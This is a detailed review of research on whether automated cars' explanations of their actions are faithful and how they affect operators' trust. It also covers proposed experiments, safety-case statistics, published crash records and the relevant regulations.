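Only the differences in understanding were statistically significant, with the terse reasons rated above both alternatives. The long explanations had the highest trust score, so in this small study people didn't give the most trust to the message they thought helped them most. The study measured only whether participants felt they understood, and didn't test whether they could predict the vehicle's next move. The significance tests also seem to treat each person's three ratings as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

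Listing several reasons is useful when the explanations are guesses. In one mission, the likeliest reason changed between the operator's first and second questions, so an operator shown only one reason would have started with the wrong one. The explanations in this study came from a decision tree built from an expert's spoken commentary, so they were guesses about the vehicle. Several reasons marked "medium confidence" convey that uncertainty more accurately than a single firm statement.

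Driving researchers tend to give the opposite advice. In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work which found that explanations given during an action, or just before it, demand more mental effort, and recommend naming only the most important cause. Their own study analyses how people phrase explanations and doesn't test how people react to them. Each piece of advice may suit a different kind of operator. A driver at 50 km/h can't compare two hypotheses, but a remote assistant looking at a stationary car can. The explanation "Stopped for the van (high confidence) or for an object on the crossing (low confidence)" would direct the assistant's attention to the crossing.

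### How passengers react to mistakes they can see

Some studies have deliberately given people wrong explanations. In the largest, *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), 232 people watched videos of simulated drives from inside the car. Their average age was under 24, and many were students. Each person saw nine scenarios three times. The car drove the same way each time and only the explanation changed, for example from "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" to "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" and then to "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

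| | Right action, right reason | Right action, wrong reason | Wrong action, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell, since the driving was lawful and never changed. But the viewers' reaction seems fairly reasonable, because a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian may have poor perception and might not drive correctly next time. Confidence in the driving was about 0.45 points lower when the wrongly stated action would have caused an accident, had the car taken it, than for other wrong actions.

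Every scene in the analysis is like the 100 that the car handles in the invented trial, so taking over would have been needless. Viewers couldn't actually take control, but 63.5% wanted to even with a correct explanation, and 84.0% wanted to with the worst one. The study has no scene in which the car fails, so it can't show whether bad explanations would have helped anyone catch a failure.

A bigger limitation is that viewers could see every mistake, because the errors were in grounding and in agreement with the action, not in causal faithfulness alone. The study supports the view that people lose trust when they notice that an explanation is wrong, but it can't show how they respond to a false reason that looks right.

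Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, asked whether cars should hide small perception errors from passengers. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the spoken explanations were too vague to reveal errors, using "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a car. The explanations on the other two rides were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The errors never affected the driving.

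| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety, out of 7 | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety, out of 7 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of wanting to take over, out of 7 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses for feeling confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Vague explanations didn't make people feel any safer than specific explanations with a single error. Frequent errors made them more anxious. Their wish to take over, which they weren't allowed to act on, was significantly stronger with frequent errors than with vague explanations, but not significantly stronger than with one error.

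Some of this anxiety could be useful in an operator. The researchers compared passengers' gaze with that of a team member who knew the rides and kept watching the lane and any relevant road users. On average, passengers' gaze was closest to this standard on the ride with the most errors. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to check that the car's decisions were right, as a safety driver should. The gaze result is only a hint, because the routes differed between rides and the standard was one person's gaze. In the journal version, *A transparency paradox?* (2025), the team recommends systems that adapt to how much different people need to know, and notes that telling operators about perception errors could help them recognise when to take control remotely.

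Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested visual explanations on passengers in real cars, using mixed reality to draw them over the view. The displays showed what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, so passengers may not need reasons for the car's decisions to feel safer and trust it more. The researchers also found that an estimate of traffic risk could determine when to show an explanation, which helps when passengers have too much information.

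A display like this might suit a safety driver better than a sentence would. At the crossing, it would outline the van and leave the pedestrian unmarked. The driver would still have to notice the missing outline within a second, and an experiment on passengers' comfort can't show whether a driver would do that.

### Explanations with nothing in them

The strongest evidence against using trust to judge explanations comes from a study of an app that recommends meals. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed their details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got explanations that covered calories, nutritional values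 and the app's certainty.

| Out of 10 people | No explanations | Empty explanations | Detailed explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations raised trust almost as much as the detailed ones, and they seem to have changed what people did. But with so few participants, the difference between 0 and 4 salads could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). The app was also a mock-up with fixed recommendations and no algorithm behind them. Even the detailed explanations described calculations that never took place, so they were no more faithful than the empty ones.

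A car's version would be "Slowing because conditions require it." This may not work as well on a driver. A driver sees within seconds whether the car slows for a pedestrian, whereas a bad lunch recommendation does no visible harm during a 15-minute test. Poor explanations also backfired in two other studies outside driving. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's prediction. Participants shown explanations designed to be plausible but not faithful were less likely to follow the AI than those shown no explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

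People in all these studies seem to have judged the software partly by their impressions of its explanations. This raised their trust in some cases and lowered it in others, but their trust did not depend on how well the software worked in either case. A misleading explanation can therefore damage calibration by leading people to trust a good car too little or a bad car too much.

Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. The CW-Net researchers did something similar when they gave their control group generic explanations. A trial with drivers should make both comparisons, because otherwise any improvement might come merely from hearing an explanation. If drivers who hear "Slowing because conditions require it" make as many correct takeovers as those who hear the controller's real reason, the real reason isn't helping them take over correctly.

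### An experiment that separates consistency from coherence

None of these studies varied consistency and coherence separately. Kaufman and colleagues added a wrong action to a wrong reason, but they never gave a wrong action with a right reason, or a reason that argued against the stated action. To find out whether an operator needs both properties, researchers would have to give different groups of drivers different messages about the same stop. For the car that misses the pedestrian and stops for the van, the messages could be these:

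| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| **The real reason** | "A stationary vehicle is blocking the lane, so the car has to slow. The car is slowing." | "A stationary vehicle is blocking the lane, so the car can keep its speed. The car is slowing." |
| **A false reason** | "A pedestrian is on the crossing, so the car has to slow. The car is slowing." | "A pedestrian is on the crossing, so the car can keep its speed. The car is slowing." |

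All four messages are about the same length, describe objects that are really there, and state the manoeuvre the car carries out. They differ only in whether they name the object that made the controller stop and whether the reasoning makes sense. Of two further groups, one would hear an empty message and the other would hear nothing.

The experiment could run as follows:

1. **Practice.** Each driver supervises about 30 simulated stops and hears one type of message throughout. Whenever there is a pedestrian on a crossing, there is also a vehicle stopped beyond it, so the false reason never looks false.
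2. **Test.** The car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it and no van. It keeps its speed and gives no message. The simulator records whether the driver brakes in time.
3. **Comparison scenes.** Some drivers meet a van with no pedestrian before the test, and others meet an empty crossing. Any takeover in these scenes is needless.
4. **Questions.** Drivers rate their trust and predict the car's behaviour in further scenes. This comes last because the questions could warn them about the fault.

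If the case for consistency is right, drivers who heard the real reason in coherent form should brake in time most often. Those who heard the coherent false reason should do so least often, perhaps even less often than those who heard nothing, but report the most trust. The effect of incoherence is harder to predict. It might make a true message useless, or it might make drivers doubt a false one. In the second case, training a model to write more coherently without correcting its reasons would make drivers less safe.

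The experiment would need far more people than the studies above, such as Koo and colleagues' study of 64. After one near miss, a driver will watch every crossing, so each driver provides only one useful result. Suppose 70% of drivers brake in time after hearing the real reason and 50% after hearing the false one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 90 drivers to hear each kind of reason, or 45 for each of the four messages. To detect an equally large difference between the effect of consistency with coherence and its effect without coherence, they would need four times as many drivers, about 720 in total.

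A cheaper version would show people recordings and ask whether the car will slow. Each person could answer many times, as in *AutoPreview*, but the test would leave out the pressure of having one second to act. This format would suit remote assistants better. They could read a stopped car's request for help, with one of the four types of message attached, and decide whether to approve its plan. The researchers would count the bad plans they approved and the good plans they rejected, and time each decision.

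## Deciding whether the evidence warrants trust

Engineers usually assemble the evidence about an automated car in a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A safety case for explanations has to state what the operator may rely on and in which conditions, so that testers know which scenes to test. For a partly automated car, the statement might be "In daylight, on dry roads and at up to 50 km/h, the driver may rely on the car's messages about crossings."

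That sentence breaks down into five claims.

| Claim, in the stated conditions | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement: at most 1% of messages state a manoeuvre that the car doesn't carry out | Compare each message with the car's recorded movement, including stops by the emergency-braking backup | Seven or more mismatches in 300 scenes |
| Causal faithfulness: at most 1% give a reason that the decision didn't depend on | Remove the cited object from the controller's input, with and without the other objects present | In seven or more of 300 scenes, removing it never changes the action |
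| Grounding: at most 1% misdescribe the scene | Compare each message with labels that people made from the recordings | Seven or more false descriptions in 300 scenes |
| Coherence: at most 1% contradict themselves or give a reason that doesn't support the action | Have people and a rule-based checker read each message | Seven or more such messages in 300 scenes |
| Better decisions: drivers who get the messages miss fewer necessary takeovers, without many more needless ones | Give drivers the real messages, empty messages or none, at random | In a trial large enough to detect a useful difference, drivers miss as many with the real messages as with the empty ones |

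The company should set these limits before it runs the tests. Otherwise it could dismiss each scene that went badly because the road was damp or the light was fading. The case also needs separate evidence that the car drives well, since a car can drive badly and still produce accurate explanations of its actions.

### How many scenes are enough

Suppose engineers test 300 scenes and find no message that disagrees with the car's action. If the true rate of disagreement is *p* and the scenes are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

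*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

If the true rate were 1%, the engineers would get a clean run only about one time in twenty. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the bound after *n* clean scenes at roughly 3/*n*, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean scenes.

One disagreement in 300 scenes raises the bound to 1.6%, and the engineers would need about 475 scenes with only that one disagreement to bring the bound back to 1%. Seven or more disagreements in 300 would be unlikely (about a 3% chance) if the true rate were 1%, which is why seven counts as a refutation in the table. With one to six, the claim is still undecided and the engineers need more scenes.

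Whether a 1% error rate is good enough depends on how often the car gives an explanation. If it gives one every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, three or four will be wrong each hour. To support a limit of one wrong explanation in ten hours, engineers would need nearly 11,000 scenes with no wrong explanations.

The calculation assumes that the scenes are independent and that engineers drew them at random from the stated conditions. Ten runs at each of 30 crossings make 300 scenes, but runs at the same crossing tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of scenes by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per crossing and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 scenes count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises to 5.5%. Successive video frames from one stop provide even less independent evidence.

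The tests can also be wrong. If a test for faithfulness catches only 80% of false reasons, a clean run of 300 supports an upper bound of about 1.25% on the rate of false reasons. If engineers test agreement, faithfulness, grounding and coherence on separate sets of scenes, with an upper bound of 1% for each type of defect, up to 4% of messages could still have some defect. If they instead score each message on all four in the same scenes, a clean run puts the upper bound for messages with any defect near 1%.

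### Looking for scenes in which the controller fails

A driver most needs a true message when the controller is about to make a mistake, and random sampling finds few such scenes. If the controller fails in one scene out of 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 random scenes contain no failure. The messages could be false every time the controller fails and still pass the test. Collecting 300 failures would take about 300,000 random scenes.

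Engineers therefore have to over-sample failures. They can find failures in logged takeovers and near misses, or create them by removing a pedestrian from the planner's list of objects. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes two kinds of analysis that help. One finds the smallest change to a scene that prevents the failure, which is useful for repairing the car. The other finds the elements that are enough to reproduce the failure whatever else changes. If a pedestrian on an otherwise empty crossing is enough to make the car drive on, engineers can vary everything else and collect many failing scenes. Those scenes all show the same fault, though, so they shouldn't count as independent failures.

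Results from an over-sampled test need reweighting. Suppose engineers test 400 scenes that the car handles and 100 that it doesn't, and find 2 false messages in the first set and 30 in the second. The raw rate, 32 out of 500, is 6.4%. On the road, where only one scene in 1,000 is a failure, the rate would be

0.999 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 30% = 0.53%

The messages would be right 99.5% of the time but would mislead the driver in about 30% of the scenes in which the car needs help. The safety case should give both figures. The 30% may be too low because it covers only the kinds of failure that engineers found or thought of.

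### When the case has to be reopened

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. An update to perception can change which objects reach the planner, and retraining a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model can change the driving, the text and how well the two match. If only the wording of the messages changes, the evidence about the driving still holds, but claims about the messages and their effect on drivers need to be tested again.

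Engineers can start by rerunning the old scenes, but they also need scenes that the developers haven't seen. A new version that fixes the faults found in the old scenes will probably do well on them even if it hasn't improved anywhere else.

An update can make drivers' expectations wrong too. A driver who has supervised the old version for a year has learned where it needs help. If the new version brakes later, or handles a different kind of crossing badly, that experience will lead them to predict its behavior wrongly until the company tells them what has changed.

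A new driving area means the evidence needs to be reassessed, because the old scenes are no longer a random sample of what the car will encounter. Crossings may look different, and cyclists may ride in places they didn't in the old area. If stopped vehicles were nearly always present at busy crossings in the old city but aren't in the new one, a planner that stops only for vehicles will start to drive past pedestrians, even though its software hasn't changed.

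### The case for relying on the driving record

Many people would judge the car by how often it crashes rather than by its explanations, and they have a good argument. An operator or passenger ultimately cares about what the car does, and a crash record measures that in real traffic, with hazards at their real frequency. It also covers faults that no engineer thought to test. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it did. An explanation adds a second system that can be wrong, and a convincing explanation can raise trust in a bad car. On this view, a company with a good record should publish it and not display explanations. Buijsman (2026), however, argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* for requiring explainability from AI systems.

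Waymo has the most impressive published record. It reports over 270 million miles of fully autonomous driving in five American urban areas through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. These figures count crashes regardless of fault. In a paper on its first 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, which would be hard to achieve with a planner that ignored pedestrians. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has undergone peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data.

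The company's comparisons depend on its own estimate of how often humans would have crashed on the same streets. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is still well supported. It amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Chance alone could shift the percentage by only about three points either way.

The figure for serious injuries is based on far fewer crashes. Waymo reports a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer crashes, over the 220 million miles up to March, which implies about 3 crashes where humans would have had 50. The 95% range for a count of 3 is 0.6 to 8.8. Even if the human estimate is exact, the true reduction could therefore be as high as about 99% or as low as about 82%, which would still be a large improvement.

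Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion. The United States has slightly more than one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, even if automated vehicles drove 270 million miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the human average.

The evidence is weaker for any single place or software version. Of the miles driven up to March, 5.4 million were in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance if they crashed at the average rate for the five areas. Even if the cars had no serious crashes there, the upper bound on their serious-crash rate would be about two and a half times the human rate. Trusting the cars in Atlanta therefore requires assuming that the results from Phoenix and San Francisco apply there too.

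A major update raises the same problem. Human drivers would have about 4.5 serious crashes over 20 million miles, so if a new version had none, the upper bound on its crash rate would be two-thirds of the human rate. Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace it could cover 20 million miles in five weeks, while a company with 100 test cars would need years. Quartz also reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so their record is weak evidence of how safely they would drive elsewhere.

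### A good record can depend on the operator

A supervised car's safety record reflects its drivers' interventions as well as its automation. Suppose a partly automated car would hit a pedestrian at one in 10,000 occupied crossings, and its drivers prevent 99% of these collisions. The published record would show one collision per million occupied crossings. A driver who saw that figure and stopped paying attention would remove most of the protection behind it. Waymo's record has the same limitation to a smaller degree, because remote assistants sometimes helped its cars.

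For a passenger in a driverless car, the car's driving record is the best reason to trust it, and an explanation adds little. A supervising driver also has to decide when to take over, and even a count of past takeovers doesn't help much with that decision unless it is broken down by situation.

Explanation tests can also find faults sooner than a driving record can. Suppose a planner never reacts to pedestrians, but 999 out of 1,000 occupied crossings also have a stopped vehicle just beyond them. The car stops for the vehicle at those 999 crossings, and they are recorded as successes. It drives dangerously through the remaining one, and even that may not end in a crash. An engineer can find the fault in a single test by deleting the stopped vehicle from any of the 999 scenes and seeing the car drive on. The safety driver who noticed CW-Net's low score for a cyclist found a similar fault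 while the backup was still preventing every collision.

These tests can't measure how often a fault matters on the road, and they can't detect a cause that nobody thought to vary. Passing them doesn't make up for a bad record. They do help engineers choose which conditions the safety case should cover. If the planner stops only for vehicles, the case shouldn't cover crossings until engineers have fixed the planner.

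An operator also cannot treat an unchanged explanation as a sign that nothing is wrong. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) disturbed 1,996 real clips with effects such as fog, darkness and glare-like brightness, and analysed how a driving VLA responded. The model's text has separate fields for the action, its target and the reason. In the quarter of disturbed cases where the planned trajectory moved furthest, by about 15 metres or more, at least one of these fields changed only 48.4% of the time. In the rest, an operator would have read the same action, target and reason for a very different trajectory. Some of these trajectories may have been the same manoeuvre at a different speed, but 15 metres is half the distance to the crossing in the running example.

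### What laws and standards require

Regulators ask that operators be given information and that data be recorded, but none of the main rules prescribes a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

| Rule | Information for the operator | Recorded reasons | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance | Yes, about the system's status, with warnings for inattentive drivers | No, but manufacturers must monitor and report safety-critical events | No |
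| UN rules on automated driving systems | Yes, as part of the requirements on interaction with users | Safety-relevant data, which may help investigators work out the reasons | None prescribed |
| EU AI Act | For cars, only through vehicle rules | For cars, only through vehicle rules | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, when the person in charge must take over | Data, where regulations require it | No |
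| UL 4600 | As far as the safety case depends on it | As far as the safety case depends on it | Only if the developer claims faithfulness |

Regulation 171 applies to partly automated cars. A car can meet its requirement to display the system's status without giving any reason for braking.

The newer UN rules cover cars that do the whole driving task. They consist of a regulation for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale, and a global technical regulation that countries may write into their own law. UN News (2026) expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote. But member countries have six months from 28 July to object to the type-approval regulation (United Nations, 2026). It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

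Both instruments require a safety case and driving at least as safe as a competent and careful human's. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer could therefore include the table of claims above in its safety case, but a regulator following this approach is unlikely to require it. Cars must also carry a recorder that, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, stores safety-relevant performance data. An engineer could use this data to check a stated reason only if it includes the planner's inputs and the message shown at the time.

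The EU AI Act sets requirements for transparency, record-keeping and human oversight of high-risk AI, but these apply to cars only when lawmakers write them into the type-approval rules. Taylor Wessing (2025) expects guidelines specific to the car industry. Modulos, which sells software for complying with such laws, says that after this year's amendments, the duties for vehicles apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, the relevant EU law for driverless cars is mainly type-approval law, including *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

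The UK Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves much of the detail to regulations. It also bans marketing that could mislead people into thinking a car can drive itself. That ban concerns claims about what the car can do, so it probably wouldn't cover a false explanation for a single stop. An earlier Law Commission consultation paper went further on explanations. Omeiza and Kunze report that it passed on the National Physical Laboratory's recommendation that investigators should be able to query a car's decision-making system after an incident, with key data stored from before, during and after it. They criticise the paper for not turning this into detailed requirements.

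UL 4600 is a standard, not a law, and covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It is based on a safety case, so what it requires of explanations depends on what the developer claims. If the developer argues that remote assistants keep the cars safe by reading the cars' messages, an assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that the messages are true.

ISO/PAS 8800, an industry specification on AI in road vehicles, comes closest to requiring an account of causes. According to Priyadershi and colleagues, it requires safety analysis to identify the faults and errors in the chain that leads from a triggering condition to dangerous behaviour. A ranked list of influences, such as SHAP produces, can't meet this requirement because it doesn't show what led to what. The researchers derived 19 criteria from this specification and three other publications, then scored six kinds of explanation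 on each. Causal models scored 8 out of 8 for identifying hazards, while the best alternative scored 3.

The scores depend on a reading of "causal" that requires evidence from interventions, and Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would favour causal models less. They are all NVIDIA employees and did the scoring themselves. The scores rate the type of explanation, not its accuracy, so a causal model with the wrong links would still get 8 out of 8. In their trial, the causal model found a path from the disturbance to the trajectory for only three of the seven kinds of disturbance, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips found an effect for all seven.
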